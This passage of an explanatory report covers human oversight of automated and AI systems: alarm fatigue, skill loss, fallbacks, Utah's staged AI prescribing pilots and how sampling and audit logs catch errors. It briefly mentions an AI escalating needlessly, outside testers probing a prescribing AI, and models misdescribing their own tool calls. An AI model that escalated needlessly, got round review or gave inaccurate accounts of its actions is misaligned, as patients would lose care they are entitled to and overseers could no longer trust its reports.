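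An alarm can't help the person next to the robot, because even an interlock that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 stops the arm with only a tenth of a second to spare. The safeguard has to be automatic. Bainbridge (1983), in the influential paper *Ironies of Automation*, made a similar distinction for process plants. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argued against building the process.

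The column's operator has five minutes to spare only if understanding the problem takes no more than ten. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has not been following the column may need as long, and even 15 minutes would be too late to stop the interlock from tripping.

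A good controller can also delay the discovery of a fault. If a valve slowly clogs, the controller opens it further and the level stays on target. Nothing looks wrong until the valve is fully open, and by then the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted control systems to monitor their own actions for anything unusual, such as opening a valve further than normal.

Software might shorten the middle steps. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes an AI model that handles upsets in a simulated plant. Before accepting certain changes, a separate program simulates the next six hours and rejects any change it predicts would shut the plant down. The simulation assumes three minutes for each decision.

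### How many alarms sound, and how many matter

According to the studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators therefore rely mostly on alarms to detect problems.

In a plant, engineers set the alarm limit between the normal range and the point at which an interlock acts. According to guidance from the British safety regulator, HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, operators should have enough time between the alarm and the interlock to carry out a planned response. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* (2026), another test of AI agents, has 22 alarms arranged this way, so a worsening fault triggers an alarm, then an interlock, and finally a plant stop. Each alarm switches off at a slightly different reading from the one that switches it on. Acknowledging an alarm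 does not change the plant.

Hospital staff often don't set alarm limits for each patient. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* reports that intensive care units commonly keep the manufacturer's presets or the previous shift's settings. In the ward studied in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, only 35 of the 1,873 alarms about a patient's condition came from a limit that someone had changed.

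Alarm counts in intensive care vary widely. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* describes a unit whose monitors gave 600,452 alarms in 31 days, or about 41 an hour for each occupied bed. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* found a median of 119 alarms per patient per day in eight Berlin units, or about five an hour. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. In the first unit, staff acted on 5% of the alarms. Some of the rest may have deserved a response, but *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) cites estimates that 72% to 99% of alarms need none.

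Control rooms have a stricter benchmark. The widely used industry guide EEMUA 191 recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. One bed in the busier hospital unit produced almost seven times the recommended steady rate. Plants have exceeded the benchmark by far more. Investigators at Esso once counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

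Alarms are harder to manage during upsets. Honeywell's *Best Practices in Alarm Management* (2009) reported that plants could keep to the recommended average alarm rate, but that no operator console in the study stayed within the limit for bursts throughout. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* says that several hundred alarms in the ten minutes after an upset are quite common, and that operators then acknowledge them without looking. One broken pump can set off many alarms at once, so operators get the most alarms when it is hardest to understand what is happening.

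*Alarm fatigue* is the loss of sensitivity that comes from hearing too many alarms that don't matter. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured how long staff took to confirm alarms at three Swedish hospitals. The monitors gave 396,011 alarms in two months, about 85% of them for technical problems such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and the next level in 132 seconds, but a quarter of the second group took almost 15 minutes or longer. Staff were barely slower to confirm the most severe alarms in busier hours, and it took 128 extra alarms an hour to add one second.

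These figures are more reassuring than the term "fatigue" suggests, because staff could evidently still tell the urgent sound from the others. But confirming an alarm is only the first step of a takeover, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were real or what happened to the patients. Nobody was specifically responsible for the central screens, and a physician told the interviewers that colleagues may not react because they assume an alarm is someone else's problem.

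Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms, with mixed results. Ferreira and colleagues describe a project that adjusted limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15% and reduced needless alarms by up to 43%. Another study in their review found more alarms after staff tailored the limits to patients, and a pooled analysis found only a small effect overall. Few of the studies checked whether patients did better. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found it uncertain whether improvements last.

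A short delay before alarms sound would remove some of the alarms that end by themselves. In the gynaecological unit, 28% of alarms were momentary. The delay takes time that a person may need to take over, so it suits a slow fall in oxygen better than a stopped heart. Plants have a simpler remedy. A small number of alarm points cause about half of all alarms, often because an instrument is faulty or a limit is too close to normal operation, and engineers can repair the instrument or move the limit.

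### What a stop leaves running

Stopping a machine doesn't always remove the danger. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for industrial machinery, defines three kinds of stop. The first cuts the power immediately, the second brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power, and the third brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be one of the first two. Even after an emergency stop, an unpowered robot arm may hold a worker's hand against a table until someone releases the brake.

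| System | What continues after a stop | Who can stop it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Insulin already under the skin works for hours | The wearer, or a carer | Pen or syringe, and a glucose meter |
| AI controller on a distillation column | Heat and flow continue | Operators on shift | Conventional control, with valves set by hand if necessary |
| Robot arm | A load or a trapped hand stays where it is | Anyone who can reach the button | A worker does the job, or the job waits |
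| Household assistant | Sent messages and placed orders stand, and its access to accounts remains | The account holder | The user runs the errand |

In the plant, switching off the AI hands the operators a running column, and somebody has to control it within minutes.

Supervisors can also stop a system too rarely or too often. The ENEOS operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. Bainbridge mentions a plant with the opposite problem, where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. A needless shutdown reduces output and can create risks, since people often carry out the start-up by hand even in plants that shut down automatically. The AI model in the simulated plant had instructions not to shut it down if the model predicted that a disturbance would peak below the limit.

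### A bed without a fallback

Eight Sleep, an American company, sells a mattress cover that regulates a bed's temperature and can work with a base that raises the sleeper. Prices start at $2,000, plus a monthly subscription for the software that makes the adjustments. According to The Verge's *Eight Sleep adds ‘outage mode’ to smart beds*, customers could change the settings only through an app that needed the company's cloud service.

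That service ran on Amazon Web Services, which failed on 20 October 2025. Beds stayed at their last settings. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* lists reports of overheating, and The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* quotes a customer whose bed was stuck in an inclined position. The problems began during the night, and Amazon had restored its services by six the next evening, Eastern time.

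The customers who complained had noticed the fault and knew what they wanted to change, but they had no working control. Soon afterwards Eight Sleep released an "outage mode", which lets users turn the bed on or off, change its temperature and flatten its base from a phone connected directly by Bluetooth. The company may have known about the problem for months. *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* reports that, after an earlier outage in June, a user said the company had told him it was working on an offline mode. The article also points to a commercial reason for delay, since a bed that works well offline makes a compulsory subscription harder to justify.

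A fallback has to be independent of the part that failed. Bluetooth control of a smart bed still works when the cloud service or home router fails, but not when the phone battery is flat. A button on the bed would work in all three cases. Automated insulin systems don't need a cloud connection for dosing because the dosing program runs on the pump or the wearer's phone. If the phone stops working, the wearer needs a pump that keeps delivering background insulin, or an insulin pen.

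### Bainbridge's irony

Most of these fallbacks end with a person doing the job by hand. Bainbridge argued that automation makes the person worse at it. In her account, designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who mainly watches the system and takes over when it fails. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes the same division in modern plants, where recovery from alarms is usually left to operators because the possible causes are too varied to program.

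Taking over requires skill that the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, but after years of only watching may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a novice does. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary operation.

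Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation of operators would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to intervene in them.

Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with scattered studies but includes no measurement of operators before and after automation. Recent medical research includes such a measurement for a related case.

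### Did endoscopists get worse?

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of how well they search. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen and used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

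The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop of six percentage points, which could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5, remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 examinations and averaged almost 28 years of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the field, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

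The study compared two periods without random assignment, and other things besides the software changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity at the centres, and they carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period. Endoscopists may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long each endoscopist spent looking. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which can happen by chance alone.

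Another result from the study casts doubt on the explanation that doctors simply lost skill. In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than the same doctors had found without AI in the first period. In randomised trials, such software raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average, so either it helped unusually little here or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

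Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a prospective trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting change in either direction.

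The Norwegian result is better evidence about lasting skill, because the same doctors went through every phase and nobody used AI in the last one. However, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, and the 5 mm threshold excludes small growths that the Polish measure includes. The Norwegian researchers suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, and may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect help. That lapse of attention would pass once the AI was gone. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection over three years, though doctors may also have improved with time.

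Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tests the situation that worried Bainbridge most. The endoscopists kept handling the instrument and looking at the screen, with or without AI. A plant operator whose controller has run for a year without a takeover has had much less practice.

### Practice, drills and fewer systems per person

Bainbridge's first remedy was a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice for plants where that would be impractical. In 2013 the FAA similarly encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. A year later Stephen Casner and colleagues reported in *Human Factors* on a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such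 as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

On that evidence, a manual session should make the operator diagnose and plan as well as move the valves. In the Polish study, doctors did about half of the examinations without AI after its introduction, yet detection without AI still fell. If the fall was real, regular manual practice alone did not prevent it. Mori told Scientific American that nobody has an established solution to the loss of skill.

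Drills prepare people for events that manual sessions rarely include. According to Bainbridge, a basic simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires an accurate one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general ways of solving problems rather than a fixed response to each alarm. Bainbridge also warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That is a reason to tell staff that some faults will be tests. A useful drill for insulin pump users is to spend part of a day on injections and check that the pen hasn't expired.

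Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that training, procedures and better design can, like automation, make a problem worse. The clearest example in Bainbridge's paper is procedures. Bainbridge points out that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

Organisations also limit how much one person watches. European rules normally allow airport staff to look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, within the half-hour that Bainbridge cites. California allows an intensive care nurse no more than two patients. The benefit of such a limit depends on how often systems need help at the same time. If each delivery robot in a hospital needs rescuing once an hour and a rescue takes five minutes, a person looking after two robots has about an 8% chance of being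 busy with one when the other calls. With six robots the chance is about 42%, and the wait can delay the start of the takeover by up to five minutes. That delay is usually acceptable for a delivery robot stopped in a corridor, but not for a patient whose ventilator has failed.

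## Loosening supervision in stages: Utah's AI prescribing pilots

There is usually more time to correct a wrong prescription than a failed ventilator, because a pharmacist can phone the patient the next day. Prescribing therefore suits *staged release*, in which people approve every decision at first, then check each one after it is made, and finally check only a sample. At ENEOS, operators similarly approved the AI controller's settings for six months before it moved the valves itself. Utah is now trying this method on prescriptions and has published many of its terms and some early results.

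Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, and the state's licensing division can agree not to enforce certain rules against a named company for up to 12 months at a time. Doctronic has used such an agreement since the start of 2026 to let its AI renew existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI has written initial acne prescriptions since October, and Legion Health plans to renew psychiatric prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two further agreements, one for another renewal service and one for pelvic-floor exercise plans.

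### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Despite the word "draft" in the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. A patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks the name against the verified identity. If it can't do this, it stops and gives the patient an email address for technical support.

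The software next queries Surescripts, a network that holds Americans' prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it still works, what side effects and allergies they have, what else they take, and whether they have been ill or had the right blood tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy or escalates the case.

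Conflicting information, a complicated case or signs of a drug-related problem trigger escalation. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to a physician.

The AI may only renew prescriptions a clinician has already written, at the same dose, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and from a list of about 190 drugs. The list excludes controlled substances such as opioids and stimulants, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. Doctronic's public chatbot discusses all kinds of symptoms with tens of thousands of people a day, so the company's software can do much more than Utah permits here. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even when no physician has looked at it.

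### Three stages and the conditions for moving on

Under the signed agreement, physicians review the renewals of the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter. Between the first and second stages, the AI goes from level 5 to level 7 on the ten-level scale, although the software and the list of drugs stay the same.

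*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while the signed agreement counted 250 patients in total. The state has since changed its rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

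The new rule is an improvement. Under the old one, if 4% of requests were for blood thinners, 250 requests of all kinds would include only ten for blood thinners, and the AI could have started renewing them alone based on its record with blood pressure pills. The list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, the first stage now takes at least 2,250 prescriptions.

Nolla's AI has more to decide, because it diagnoses a condition and starts a treatment. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and uploads photos of their face. The software scores the acne and recommends one of eight creams or gels, according to Entrepreneur's *Utah's Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions*. Rules that Utah calls *hard stops* require it to refuse or escalate some cases, including severe acne and pregnancy.

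In Nolla's first stage, two independent physicians with Utah licences must approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the company needs an agreement rate of at least 95% and no missed hard stops. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, after the pharmacy has received them, and later check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

Accounts differ on how many patients each stage covers. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the second stage would cover about 500 patients, while Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* gives 100 patients for the first stage and 400 for the second. The state's FAQ describes the 95% as a rate over "hundreds of cases", which would be a tougher test than 100 patients.

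According to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary, Legion's terms include the strictest pass marks. Its AI may renew common drugs for depression and anxiety, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | First prescriptions for mild to moderate acne | Renewing some psychiatric drugs |
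| Prior approval | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients, two physicians each | First 250 requests |
| Condition for moving on | State approval; the signed agreement sets no percentage | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Over 98% agreement |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
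| Later sampling | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month | A random sample each month |
| Status | In the first stage when the state last reported | Started in October 2026 | Due to start by the end of 2026 |

In April the state confirmed that Doctronic was still in the first stage, and it does not appear to have announced since then that any group of drugs has moved past that stage. Doctronic's 12-month term ran to October 2026, and the office must decide whether to extend it. Legion had not started by 2 December, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026). Physicians have been approving the prescriptions in both running pilots, despite headlines about AI prescribing without doctors.

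### Doctronic's first results

The state published its first figures after five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI advised renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the advised renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

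Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend renewing 720, of which physicians would approve about 655 and withhold 65. It would escalate the other 280, of which 193 would need a physician and 87 would not. The AI and the physicians would agree on 848 requests, or 85%.

The 65 renewals matter more than the 87 needless escalations, which took some of a physician's time. In the second stage, those 65 would reach the pharmacy before anyone asked for the missing test. The danger depends on the drug and the patient. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, Doctronic rated its early disagreements on a published scale of medical risk and none rated above "minor-to-moderate", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months.

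Some accounts of the pilot also report that at least one of two reviewers agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. TechTarget's account of the state's data doesn't include this figure, and it would be a weak measure even if confirmed, because only one reviewer has to agree. Two physicians who each approved 80% of renewals at random, without reading them, would produce at least one approval in 96% of cases (1 − 0.2²).

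If each reviewer disagrees with the AI in 9% of cases and both disagree in 3%, exactly one disagrees in 12% (9 + 9 − 2 × 3). The agreement rate is then 97% if either physician's approval is enough, 91% for one physician, and 85% if both must approve. The last figure is the most useful for a safety test, since one physician's doubt is a reason to look again. Nolla's first stage requires both physicians to approve.

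In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation, the office told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. This is good news for Doctronic, since nobody can expect an AI to agree with physicians more often than physicians agree with each other. It also makes Legion's 98% pass mark puzzling. If two physicians agree on about nine renewals in ten, a third physician in the AI's place would fail. Legion's cases may be much simpler, because they involve stable patients renewing a few kinds of drug at the same dose. Otherwise, a score above 98% would suggest the reviewers are approving cases without much thought.

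### Who reviews, and what they see

Doctronic's own physicians review the AI's recommendations, and the company can loosen supervision only if they mostly agree with the AI. It also has a financial reason to leave the first stage, since the $4 it charged per renewal at launch covers two minutes of a physician's time at $120 an hour. The reviewers may be entirely honest, but their agreement rate is a poor test when the company being tested pays them. They also see the AI's recommendation as they judge each case, which makes automation bias more likely.

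Even a reviewer who worked for someone else would judge each renewal from the information that the AI gathered. If the AI asked a vague question about kidney disease and the patient answered no, the physician would read "no kidney disease" and agree. The agreement rate therefore measures how well the AI applies guidelines to its own notes, but reveals little about the quality of those notes. A physician could test both by phoning a random sample of patients and asking the questions again, or by comparing the notes with the patients' medical records.

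Doctronic's application to the state relied on a study of a different task, in which its AI and board-certified clinicians assessed the same 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnoses therefore differed in 95 visits and treatments in only four. In at least 91 visits, the AI and the clinician diagnosed different conditions but proposed compatible treatments, so agreement on treatment was evidently easy to reach. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors.

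Urgent care treats people who feel ill today, whereas renewing a prescription requires judging whether a drug someone has taken for years still suits them, which may depend on a blood test they never had. A high match rate in urgent care is some evidence of the software's medical competence, but very little evidence that it will detect when a patient's condition is no longer stable.

### What passing a stage proves

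An agreement rate from a small number of cases depends partly on luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 independent cases is

P = Σ C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), for k from 95 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases agree. For p = 0.9 the sum is about 0.058, so a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would still score 95 or more about 6% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing three tests, the last two of which are Legion's.

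| True agreement rate | At least 95 of 100 | Over 98% of 250 | Over 99% of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 95% | 62% | 0.5% | Almost never |
| 98% | 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | Over 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | Over 99% | 99% | 97% |

Larger samples separate good systems from mediocre ones much better. If Nolla's 95% pass mark applies to 300 cases rather than 100, a system with a true rate of 90% has well under a 1% chance of passing. A demanding pass mark can also fail good systems. A system with a true rate of 99%, which is good enough to pass Legion's first test, would still fail it about one time in nine.

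Nolla reported over 96% agreement with doctors in tests before launch, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The company's medical adviser said the tests covered more than 10,000 cases. Chance has little effect on a figure from that many cases, but the company ran the tests itself, and live patients may take worse photographs and give less complete answers.

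The rule that Nolla's AI must miss no hard stops may be a weaker test than the 95% requirement, because few patients trigger a hard stop. If only five of the first 100 patients were pregnant or otherwise excluded, and the AI caught all five, it could still plausibly be missing up to 45% of such patients. (A system that missed 45% would catch five in a row 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.) A tester could fill this gap with invented patients. Submitting 300 applications, each with a disqualifying condition and some stating it indirectly, would reveal far more about hard stops than the pilot can. Outside testers have already attacked Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities, although the office judged that the system's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

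### What a clean record and a monthly sample can miss

Nolla's first two stages cover about 500 patients. If none of them suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be well above zero. The highest rate r that is reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^500 = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%

A rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious injuries among 10,000 patients. Other medical knowledge makes a rate that high implausible for acne creams, but not for blood thinners. A group of drugs whose first 250 prescriptions cause no harm could have a true rate of up to 1.2%. The 1,250 patients in Doctronic's original first two stages would lower the limit to 0.24%. These figures also assume that someone finds out about every injury. Doctronic has to report the adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware",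 and a patient who collapses from low blood pressure may never tell the company that sold them a renewal.

The third stage is the weakest at finding rare errors. If d of a month's renewals are dangerous and physicians review a random share s of all renewals, the chance that they see none of the dangerous ones is about (1 − s)^d. If five of 1,000 monthly renewals are dangerous, a 10% sample misses all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A 5% sample, Doctronic's lower limit, misses all five 77% of the time.

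Reviewers also have to recognise the dangerous renewals they check. If they spot only half of them, reviewing a 10% sample catches as many, on average, as perfect reviewers would catch in a 5% sample. Over three months, perfect reviewers checking a 10% sample would have a 79% chance of catching at least one dangerous renewal, but by then 15 patients would have received one.

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five within a month, physicians would have to review 45% of all renewals. Choosing cases by risk takes far fewer reviews. Suppose all five dangerous renewals fall among the 200 that involve blood thinners, steroids or patients on many drugs. If physicians use the same 100 reviews to check half of those cases, their chance of catching at least one rises from 41% to 97%. They would still need to review a small random sample of the rest, in case some dangerous renewals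 fall outside the high-risk group.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in a letter to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the physician has to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

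The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and invited the board to look at the data and at future proposals.

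The reply is sound for the first stage. It doesn't answer the objection to the second and third stages, in which some patients would get a renewal that no physician had considered first, and those stages are the purpose of the pilot. Two weeks later, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office made a fuller case on whether renewals need a physician at all. Physicians in ordinary practice often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency supply of most drugs, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Failure to take prescribed medicine is linked to an estimated 125,000 American deaths a year, so making renewals harder also carries a risk.

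The office conceded in the same memo that these comparisons are limited, because a patient's past test results matter most in long-term illness. The office's own data lend the board some support, since physicians who held back a renewal that the AI had advised wanted this kind of information.

The dispute led to several changes. Doctronic must encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, and must record why they refuse. The office decided against making either compulsory, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. The office also told Doctronic to remove a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

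Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate found in headache pills, came off the list. For blood thinners, the office proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, reduced alertness and planned surgery before each renewal, and escalate if any answer is yes. Patients would also need recent laboratory results and a physician's visit after about 90 days. The AI could no longer renew short courses of steroids by itself, and patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test. According to the memo, the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, which seems inconsistent with the proposed laboratory requirements for blood thinners and chlorthalidone.

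The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office, which has asked for its help with about 40 new proposals. Outside evaluators will also vet new proposals and check companies' data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to share de-identified patient data with state-approved auditors. Independent checks like these would make an agreement rate more credible than another thousand reviews by a company's own staff would.

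### When supervision should tighten again

The stages mostly set out how supervision loosens. For Nolla and the exercise service, the state also requires the company to report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, after which physicians return to reviewing every case. Doctronic's signed agreement gives the office more discretion, allowing it to demand a plan to fix a problem or to end the agreement at any time for any reason.

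Severe injuries are rare and show up late. A dangerous renewal in the monthly sample shows up earlier and should be treated almost as seriously. If physicians find one in a random sample of 100 from the month's 1,000 renewals, the best estimate is that about ten of the 1,000 were dangerous, and the true number could plausibly be more than 50. That is enough reason for physicians to review the other 900 and to approve new renewals in advance until someone has found the cause.

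Physicians will disagree with some of the AI's renewals in any month, so the state needs a threshold for acting on ordinary disagreements. Suppose physicians normally disagree with 2% of renewals, and the state requires full review again if they disagree with six or more in a monthly sample of 100. At the normal rate, chance alone would trigger full review in about 1.6% of months, or about once every five years. If the true rate of disagreement rose to 6%, the rule would trigger full review in 56% of months, and would very probably do so within three months.

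The escalation rate is an even quicker signal, since the company can count escalations across all cases without reviewers. At Doctronic's early rate, 1,000 requests would produce about 280 escalations, and chance would rarely move that by more than 30. The number could fall to 200 because the AI had become less cautious, its makers had tuned it to escalate less, or healthier patients were signing up. Each cause needs a different response, but in all three cases the earlier agreement rate no longer describes the current system. The office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. But a company that pays its physicians to handle escalations, 31% of which they consider needless, still has an obvious reason to want fewer.

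A new version of the software should also send at least some decisions back to prior approval. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law and health policy scholar who sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic's agreement ties the stages to numbers of patients, not to versions of the software, and its proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. The 250 prescriptions that a group of drugs needs to leave the first stage could therefore come from a version that is no longer in use by the third. The FDA's rule for the IDx-DR eye exam is stricter, since it requires a new application for a significant change. A middle course would be to run the new version on a few hundred past cases, compare its decisions with the old version's, and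 have physicians approve in advance any type of renewal on which the two differ.

Any of these rules works only if physicians are available when supervision tightens. At five minutes a case, reviewing all of 1,000 monthly renewals takes about 83 hours, and reviewing a 10% sample takes about eight. A company that has cut its physicians' hours to match the sample can't return to full review on the day it finds a problem. Its agreement should therefore require it to keep enough physicians on call for full review or to stop renewing prescriptions until it has them.

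## Records, legal duties and liability

A physician who checks a prescription renewal a month later can judge it only from what the system recorded, and the same is true of a court or an engineer looking for a fault.

### What a record has to contain

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the inputs the system received, its software version, its output, the operating limits in force, and anything a person did before or after. Suppose an insulin pump logs a sensor reading of 170 mg/dL and a dose of 0.22 units at 3.15 a.m. At 3.40 an ambulance crew measures the wearer's blood glucose at 48 mg/dL, while the sensor still shows 165. The dose suited the logged reading, so the reading was probably wrong. The investigator could use the software version to check for known defects, and the limits to see whether a clinician had raised the maximum rate the week before. The record of human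 actions would show whether the wearer had also taken a large dose by hand at midnight.

A log also has to distinguish approval from no response. In the Shanghai hospital where a prescription went through if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, a log that marked every case "passed" would make unanswered cases look as if a pharmacist had checked them. The time a reviewer takes to approve a case after it appears is also worth recording, since a reviewer who approves a complicated renewal in two seconds has not read it.

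Storage rarely limits record-keeping for simple controllers. At 200 bytes a decision, a pump that acts every five minutes fills about 21 megabytes a year, and a plant controller that acts every second fills about 6.3 gigabytes. A robot whose cameras produce 3 megabytes a second would fill 259 gigabytes in a day. Its maker will probably keep only the seconds around a stop or a collision, so the record may not show a person whom the robot never detected.

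Engineers can replay a conventional controller's decision by running the same software version on the same inputs. They often can't do this with a language model, because it may answer the same request differently each time and its provider may have since withdrawn it. The log therefore has to include the actual tool calls, with their arguments and results. The harness should write the log because it has a record of which calls ran, even if the model describes them wrongly.

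### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

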